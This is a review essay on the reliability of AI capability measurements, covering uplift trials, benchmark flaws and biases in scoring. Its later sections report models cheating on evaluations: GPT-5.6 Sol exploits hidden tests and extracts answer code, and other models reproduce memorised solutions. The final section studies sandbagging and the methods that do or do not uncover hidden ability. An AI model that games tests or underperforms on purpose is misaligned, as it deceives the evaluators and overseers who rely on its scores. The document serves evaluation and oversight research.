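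The models' age is a more serious problem. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. They warn against treating the results as a worst case, since later models, better interfaces and specialised biology tools could help novices more. An expert's judgment of the current model may deserve more weight than an old trial if the expert has found that the model removes a particular obstacle seen in the trial.

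### METR's trial of software developers

The best-known trial that seemed to contradict the benchmarks was about programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports METR's experiment with sixteen developers on open-source projects they already worked on. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

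This was surprising because models were doing well on programming benchmarks at the time. But the benchmarks measured whether a model could finish a task by itself, whereas the trial measured whether it saved time for people who knew their code extremely well. Even when a model can write most of a program, an expert might spend longer instructing and correcting it than writing the program themselves.

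In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Neither later result rules out zero effect by itself. But the difference between 19% more time and 18% less is about 2.3 standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published intervals, which is more than chance would usually produce. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged. The comparison still has problems, since only ten of the original sixteen participants returned and they may have chosen different kinds of task.

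METR put little trust in its new estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

Holding back tasks can bias the result. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the experiment, the average saving among the eight tasks METR sees is only 12.5%, even though the random draw among them is fair.

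Tasks were also hard to time when developers used several AI agents at once, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on a second while waiting can't easily say how long the first one took. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing a "material acceleration" from recent models, though it also describes this type of trial as now unreliable.

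The proposed fixes all have drawbacks. METR could pay more for a shorter, stricter experiment, or give every developer the same tasks, but fixed tasks would lose some of the realism that made the first trial valuable. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the experiment would have less statistical power.

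Records of ordinary work have no proper comparison group, but they avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. They can also reveal costs that an individual developer doesn't notice. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. Individual output had risen with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster. Counting only finished code would therefore have overestimated the benefit to the company.

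### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR has also tried to make its benchmark more like real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, covers public models and the skills needed for AI research. It adds much longer tasks than the original suite had, and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes continued exponential progress on tasks with checkable answers and weaker performance on tasks that need judgement.

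*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they deserve some caution.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design a test of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

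The models improved at designing tests. METR rated the designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Faisal's summary that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work is hard to reconcile with the newer rating, though a design could perhaps reach METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use.

Tasks like these make a benchmark more relevant but much less precise. A program can mark code the same way thousands of times, whereas a few researchers reading proposals will sometimes disagree and may change their standards from one year to the next. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

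### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Naam goes further in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, arguing that forecasters should stop relying on benchmark horizons now that some companies publish data on their own use of AI. He estimates from figures released by OpenAI and Google that agents' 80% time horizon on research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His estimate for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for unclear requests and broken tools.

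Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google, implying horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend.

The size of the gap depends partly on what Naam compared the company data with. He used horizons estimated from a general capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than METR's measurements of the same models. His rule of thumb was that every five points on the index doubles the length of task. Part of the gap could therefore come from extrapolating too far.

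Another part of the gaps could come from differences in whose working time is used. METR measures its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own specialists would take, correcting for the full tenfold difference would shrink the gaps to about 3.3 and 4.1.

METR's human times are also uncertain in other ways. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, which would widen Naam's gap slightly. The rate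 of progress on the benchmark is therefore more reliable than any particular horizon in hours.

#### Why the chosen success rate matters

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of 80% as the success threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. An agent can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still have a horizon of 16 minutes at that threshold.

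METR estimates horizons with a logistic curve, which describes how success falls as tasks get longer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(length)

Here p is the chance of success, a sets the overall level, and b is how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of OpenAI's two ranges, a curve through the two success rates for each month gives these rough results:

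| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length completed 50% of the time | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Length completed 80% of the time | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the pace on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents improved a lot on long tasks but still could not succeed four times in five, except on very short ones.

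A curve through only two points could easily be wrong, and the 80% figures require extending it well below the two-hour tasks at its lower end. But the curve suggests that Naam is right about reliability, and that someone looking at the 50% horizon could reasonably see fast progress at the same company.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests are so unclear that no agent could complete them. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed on about 94% of the rest. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it relies on an estimate of how many requests were impossible.

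Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing certain specialised code. The average therefore changes when employees give agents a different mix of tasks. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

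#### Figures that only the company can check

The most obvious objection to company data is that companies report it about themselves. OpenAI estimates how long the tasks would have taken people and whether the agents succeeded, and outsiders can't check either estimate. A company might exaggerate to impress investors or understate to avoid alarming regulators. Outside access doesn't fully solve this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

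Still, Naam has good reason to value OpenAI's figures. They describe work that employees wanted done, and OpenAI published some unflattering ones. The figures are best used to compare months within the same company, after checking whether its methods changed in between, as OpenAI's did between its September and November reports.

### How a benchmark and a trial can both be right

A benchmark usually measures the chance that a model gets a task right. An uplift trial measures a difference between people:

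uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

A model can score high on a benchmark and still provide little uplift. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of laboratory questions written by experts. Suppose also that novices ask a usable question 60% of the time and successfully carry out a correct answer 30% of the time. Their success rate with the model is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16%. If 12% of novices would have succeeded with the internet alone, the uplift is about 4 percentage points.

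Suppose a new model answers every question correctly. Success rises only to 18%, and the uplift to 6 points. But if the model still answers 90% correctly and a better interface helps novices ask a usable question 90% of the time, success rises to about 24% and the uplift to 12 points. Repeating the benchmark wouldn't show the improvement from the interface, because the experts' questions were already good.

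A model with a low benchmark score can also provide a large uplift. It might fail most questions about a project but supply the one piece of information that people couldn't find elsewhere.

These invented numbers assume that everyone has the same chances, but uplift can vary a lot between people. An average uplift of 4 percentage points could mean that the model helps every novice slightly, or that it turns one novice in twenty-five from a certain failure into a certain success. The difference matters for misuse because a single success may be enough to cause a disaster. Hong and colleagues found no group that benefited more than others, but they could check this only for cell culture because the other tasks had too few successes.

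The evidence that deserves the most weight therefore depends on whom the decision concerns. For novices using an ordinary chatbot, a recent trial with enough participants should count for more than a benchmark. For a well-funded group with its own scientists and programmers, strong results from elicitation or expert testing are a better guide, because the novices' difficulties are mostly irrelevant. A trial with human participants is hardly needed to assess a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself, since the attack may not involve a human.

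Evaluators could also use trials to learn how to interpret benchmarks. A single trial gives only one pair of numbers, a benchmark score and the uplift that went with it, so it can't show how much uplift grows as scores rise. To learn that, someone would have to repeat the biology trial with newer models, keeping the tasks and participants as similar as possible. With two or three such pairs, an evaluator could at least roughly estimate the uplift from a model too new to have been in a trial.

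## Whether a recorded success or failure is real

Any benchmark or trial result starts as a list of passes and failures. If a pass came from a leaked answer or a failure came from a faulty test, choosing among the four views won't fix the score. Such errors occur even in the best-known tests. Some raise scores and others lower them, so an evaluator can't correct for them by always distrusting only high scores or only low ones.

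### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a second version that METR calls "railfree", along with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR started running Sol on its usual software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same simple scaffold.

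METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR then calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How a cheating run counts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
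|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol would have failed the task without cheating |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done as well as in its honest runs |
| As a success | over 270 hours | – | Sol would have solved the task without cheating |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds three times and fails three times without cheating, and cheats in the other four runs. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if they count as successes. These ten runs don't show which figure is closest to the rate the model would reach without cheating.

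METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This can understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it honestly. It can also overstate ability if METR missed some of the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as an honest success. So 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate only if METR was good at detecting cheating.

Discarding the runs is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the discarded runs are mostly ones it would have failed, and the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

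A run in which a model cheats on a programming test can sensibly count as a failure in the programming score and as a success in a separate record of exploits. Counting it as a programming success is hard to defend, but extracting hidden source code from a test environment takes skill, and an evaluator worried about hacking should want to know about it.

The three estimates are so far apart partly because small differences in success rates produce large differences in time horizons. Suppose that, on METR's logistic curve, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.3. A model that succeeds on 55% of eight-hour tasks would then have a horizon of about 13 hours, and one that succeeds on 75% would have a horizon of about 100 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take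 16 hours or more, so estimates in that range depend heavily on extrapolation.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than a measurement by METR would have been. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

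A better measurement would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI attributes similar behaviour outside METR's test to Sol being overeager to finish tasks and interpreting instructions too permissively. If Sol cheated partly because the instructions didn't forbid a particular shortcut, forbidding it would show how well the model does without it.

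Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. The American centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found two kinds of cheating, both of which raise scores. In "solution contamination", the model gets hold of the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard programming benchmark. Its 500 problems come from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

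OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and most of these flaws make correct solutions fail.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the fault but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests also checked fixes for two other faults.

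The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the slowdown may have come more from the benchmark than from the models.

The audit also found an error that can inflate scores, which is that some models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement word for word. OpenAI doesn't give the share of scores that came from memory, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered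 almost impossible. If all 31 counted toward a single score, they would be worth 6.2 points.

Narrow tests and leaked solutions make each other worse. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows it recalled this parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. An equally good programmer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed. The test therefore measured memory, and comparing two models on such problems mostly shows which one was trained on more of the answers.

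Keeping test problems secret prevents direct copying, but training can still inflate a score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble the secret ones, and that some leading platforms for running tests are also platforms for training. A model may then do well on the benchmark without doing equally well on real work.

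#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark it examines are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these in detail, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

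Overly strict tests, incomplete instructions and misleading instructions all lower scores. Tests that check too little raise them, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose inadequate checking as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

A score of 80.3% means a model passed about 587 tasks. But the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, and the agents 531. So even if the model solved every sound task, it also passed at least 56 or so broken ones by the agents' count, and about 105 by the engineers'. Lenient tests can't account for all of these, since they affect only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Some of the other broken tasks may be difficult rather than impossible, or the model may have guessed what the tests required.

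A model that passes a test may also have found the answer instead of working it out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

These faults also affect how to interpret AISI's computing-budget curves. On SWE-Bench Pro, the curve was almost flat at the largest budgets, with about two thirds of single runs succeeding. If nearly a third of the tasks are broken, the curve may have flattened because few working tasks were left to solve, not because the models had reached the limit of their abilities. AISI used only a sample of the tasks, so testing this explanation would require checking which of the broken tasks were in the sample.

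#### FrontierMath

Wrong answers in the marking key make a model's score too low, because the model gets no credit for solving those problems correctly. On 11 May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its mathematics problems. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), which describes a corrected set released in June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

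Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the scores rose but the ranking of models stayed similar. This makes sense if a wrong answer key lowers every good model's score by a similar amount. The old scores could still help in choosing between two models, but they were a poor measure of how much mathematics either could do. Comparing an old model's score on the original set with a new model's score on the corrected set would also exaggerate progress, because some of the difference would come from the corrections.

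FrontierMath could also record false successes for OpenAI's models, since OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems. OpenAI has an opportunity to train on those problems that its competitors lack, though access isn't evidence that it has done so.

### When two scorers disagree

Two methods of scoring the same run can give opposite results, even if the tasks are sound and the model follows the rules. Im (2026) studied this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a benchmark where an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database, for example by cancelling a booking.

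The benchmark's built-in scorer checks the final database and the required actions against a correct answer prepared in advance. Companies usually have no such answer for real conversations, so they often use an AI judge, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did well. Im applied both methods to 2,160 conversations, which covered 90 tasks, each run three times with every combination of two agent models and four arrangements of safety checks.

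The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it marked them twice, but it agreed with the built-in scorer on only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the built-in scorer failed, and failed only 17 that the built-in scorer passed.

Those figures imply that the same agents succeeded 53% of the time according to the built-in scorer and 96% of the time according to the judge. A judge that passed every conversation without reading it would have agreed with the built-in scorer 53.4% of the time, and the actual judge agreed less than three percentage points more often. Its consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed 96% of conversations at random would agree with itself about 92% of the time.

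In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it. The built-in scorer failed it because the booking was gone from the database.

Im needed human labels to find out which scorer was right. Two people independently marked 120 conversations, and Im weighted the results to represent the full set. The built-in scorer agreed with the people on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 81.8% of conversations, and the judge agreed with them in 58.4%. The built-in scorer failed the agent in 11.2% of all conversations where the people considered the task handled correctly, and passed it in another 7.0% where they didn't.

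The original judge was a small, old model, GPT-4.1 mini, so Im repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. It did better, agreeing with the people on task correctness 73.7% of the time, but it still passed six of the eleven conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full policy document, it caught all eleven but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that were entirely correct. A simple program that checked only whether the database had changed when it shouldn't have, or hadn't changed when it should have, also caught all eleven and wrongly failed only two of the 55.

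The study covers only one benchmark, and its two human markers, one of whom was Im, worked at the same organisation. They often disagreed about whether the agent had followed company policy, so the study can't show which scorer judges that best. But it clearly shows that having a judge score the same result again can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time.

### Luck and the best of many runs

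An honest run on a sound task can still succeed by luck. For a single run, this is ordinary sampling error, which is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Reporting only the best of several runs biases the score upward, because the highest-scoring run was usually lucky.

Suppose a team tries ten scaffolds on 50 tasks, and the scaffolds make no difference at all. Every run has a true success rate of 40%, and the runs are independent. The standard error of each score is

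√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

On average, the highest of ten such scores is about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate:

40 + 1.54 × 6.9 ≈ 51%

On average, the team's "best" scaffold would therefore score about 11 points too high. With 100 useless scaffolds instead of ten, the best score would average about 57%.

It is a mistake to present the luckiest run's score as the rate to expect from a single run. Pass@10 is different because it is a legitimate measure of what a user with ten attempts could do.

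The example also assumes that the model has an independent 40% chance of solving each task on every run. If a model always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the other 30, every run scores exactly 40%, and picking the best run doesn't inflate the score. Real tests usually fall between these two cases, so 11 points is close to the worst case for runs like these.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) applies the same reasoning to groups of models. The best score in a group tends to rise as the group grows, even if the models are no better on average. The paper therefore estimates a high percentile, such as the score that 95% of models fall below, instead of the maximum. The same bias matters for late results. Far more people try a model after its release than before, so some of an apparent improvement may just reflect the larger number of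 attempts.

#### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

The standard remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and score it on another. In the example, the winner would get about 51% on the first set but 40% on average on the second, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over. METR does this by separating development tasks from test tasks.

The bias is smaller when one scaffold really is better. If nine scaffolds have a true rate of 40% and the tenth has a true rate of 60%, the tenth wins almost nine times in ten. The winner's average score is about 60% on the first set and 58% on the second.

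If the team has only 50 tasks, using 25 for each purpose raises the standard error of the final score to almost 10 points. The team could instead rerun the winning scaffold on the original 50 tasks, which would remove the luck of the first run but wouldn't show whether the scaffold happens to suit those particular tasks.

#### The Capability Frontier

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) dealt with a harder version of the problem in *The Capability Frontier*. They wanted to know how well people could do by sending each question to whichever model was best at it, so they collected ten answers per question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Picking the model with the best record on each question overestimates this, because some models will have been lucky on that question.

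If the models are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the overstatement is roughly

σ × √(2 log L / G)

Here L is the number of models, G is the number of answers each model gives to a question, and σ is how much a single answer's score varies. Collecting four times as many answers halves the bias, and adding models increases it.

Fowler and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The first was to calculate the inflated figure for different numbers of answers and see how it fell as the number grew. They fitted a curve to these figures and extended it to estimate the result with unlimited answers. In its simplest form the curve is

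inflated figure = α + β × G^(−λ)

As G grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so α is the corrected estimate. Simulations showed that this simple curve works well only with about 50 or more answers per question. With only ten, the researchers had to use a more flexible curve, and they acknowledge that extrapolating from so few answers is risky.

The other method was to build a statistical model of the answers, which gives each question a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model an aptitude for each topic. It estimates every AI model's chance of answering each question and picks the highest estimate instead of the highest observed score. A lucky streak on one question has less influence because the estimate also draws on similar questions. The method depends on reasonable assumptions about difficulty and topics, so Fowler and colleagues tested it on simulated data where they knew the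 right answer.

The uncorrected figures overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the correction lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%. On several easier benchmarks it made almost no difference, because at least one model got each question right nearly every time, which left little room for luck.

The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is how much errors would fall, compared with the best single model, if people could get ten answers from every model and a free, perfect judge picked a correct one whenever there was one. Im's results are a good reason to doubt that real judges come close to this.

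None of these corrections removes an error that recurs in every run. If one of ten scaffolds accidentally lets the model see the answers, it will probably get the highest score on the first set of tasks, and it will do so again on the second if the same leak is there. Evaluators who search for the highest score therefore also tend to select the set-up error that inflates scores the most. If they want to count the best result, they have to check it more carefully than the others.

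### An order of checks

Rerunning a test is often the first reaction to a surprising score, but a second run repeats any leak or faulty test along with everything else. It is usually better to begin with the runs that already exist:

1. Recalculate the score from the saved runs. The evaluator should check which tasks and attempts it includes, and how it counts refusals, crashes and suspected cheating. If a reasonable change in the counting rule moves the score a lot, as it did for Sol, the evaluator should report every version.

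2. Read the transcripts behind the surprise. For an unexpectedly high score, this means looking for cheating among the successes, and for a low one, looking for refusals and spurious failures. When there are too many transcripts to read, AI reviewers can search them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving them a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for anything new. These reviewers are AI judges too, so somebody should test them on transcripts already known to contain cheating.

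3. Inspect the tasks that changed the result. The most informative ones are those that a new model solved and every earlier model failed, or the reverse. An expert can check whether the instructions contain everything the tests require, and whether a correct solution written in a different way would pass. The evaluator can also ask the model what it remembers about the task.

4. Mark a sample with a second method. People should then examine the runs on which the two methods disagree, plus some on which they agree, because both methods can make the same mistake.

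5. Find out how many models, scaffolds and runs the team tried before it got this score. If it reported the best of many, the score needs a correction or a fresh set of tasks.

6. Repair the faults and run the test again, preferably on new tasks. Any model in the comparison needs the same repaired test. Otherwise the new score will partly measure the repairs, as it would in a comparison between the old and new versions of FrontierMath.

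After these checks, the evaluator can test whether the remaining difference is larger than expected by chance and look for its cause in the rest of the protocol.

The same checks should cover a random sample of unsurprising results. A team that investigates only disappointing scores will mostly find errors that made them too low, so each round of repairs will tend to raise the total. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation because it examined only problems that o3 often failed. It could find tests that were too strict, but not tests that o3 passed every time with an incomplete fix.

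## Whether the model is holding back, and how evaluators check

A test with sound tasks, a working scaffold and a correct scorer can still give a falsely low score if the model didn't try. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would let a dangerous model get the same score as a harmless one. It would also undermine estimates based on repeated failures. Sixty failures in a row put the success rate below 5% only if the model would try just as hard outside the test.

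Holding back can count as "deliberate" even if the model has no motive. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail safety tests, or that a botched attempt to remove an ability could leave it hidden but intact.

Refusals are easier to deal with because they are visible in the transcript. Weak prompting is the evaluator's mistake, and a better prompt or tool fixes it. Sandbagging can be much harder to spot, because the model may attempt the task and get it wrong, just as a model without the ability would.

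Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish hidden ability from inability by whether some reasonable prompt brings the ability out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself, so it can ask a model to act as a professional French translator but can't include a French dictionary.

### Models with a password

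Nobody knows the true ability of an ordinary model, so it is hard to tell whether a check for sandbagging has worked. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models whose hidden abilities they knew.

They started with a strong model and a much weaker one. They trained the strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weak model's answers when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without using the password. A convenient measure of success is

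recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 30% without the password, 80% with it and 75% after elicitation, the recovery is 90%.

The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, was very effective at recovering hidden performance. When the answers were long, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on one part of a subject also recovered performance on other parts, even when each part had its own password.

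The quality of the demonstrations mattered a lot. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level, and more examples didn't close the gap. This can be a problem for evaluators. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

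If nobody can write good demonstrations, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It recovered less in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution for training to strengthen.

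### Which methods recover a hidden ability

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and programming tasks to test prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs. Some models had passwords, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted their internal activity on the tested material. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on programming, the harder case, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

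Le and colleagues dispute part of that conclusion. Ordinary steering pushes the model's activity in some direction, while their version measures the activity when the model is performing honestly and sets it to that value. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered between 94% and 101% of the performance gap in eleven password-locked models, matching fine-tuning. It recovered 99%, 94% and 44% on the three models they tried from *The Elicitation Game*, and it failed on circuit-broken models.

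The method needs a few examples of the model performing honestly. Researchers who built the lock can easily get these, but an evaluator who suspects a released model of sandbagging may not know when, if ever, it is performing honestly.

More recent results are less favourable to fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on four altered versions of Mistral, an open model. The table gives the percentage accuracy after each method. "Base" is the version before training to follow instructions, and "instruct" is the version after it.

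| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the model's weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
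| The paper's own method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

An evaluator who only fine-tuned the password-locked instruct model would have concluded that it could answer about a fifth of the questions, but with five worked examples in the prompt it answered more than half. On the circuit-broken base model, the same examples did far worse than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was also erratic on the password-locked base model, where scores averaged 28.2% over five trials, with a spread of 17 points around that average.

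These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because a method's success depends partly on how firmly the researchers locked the model. But they are a good reason to try several methods and take the best valid score, since an evaluator can't know in advance whether or how an ability is hidden.

### A blind test of detection

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could detect this without being told. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged unless given a password and three that were benign. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, then another 80 in which it could.

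| | Sandbaggers caught | Benign models wrongly flagged | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

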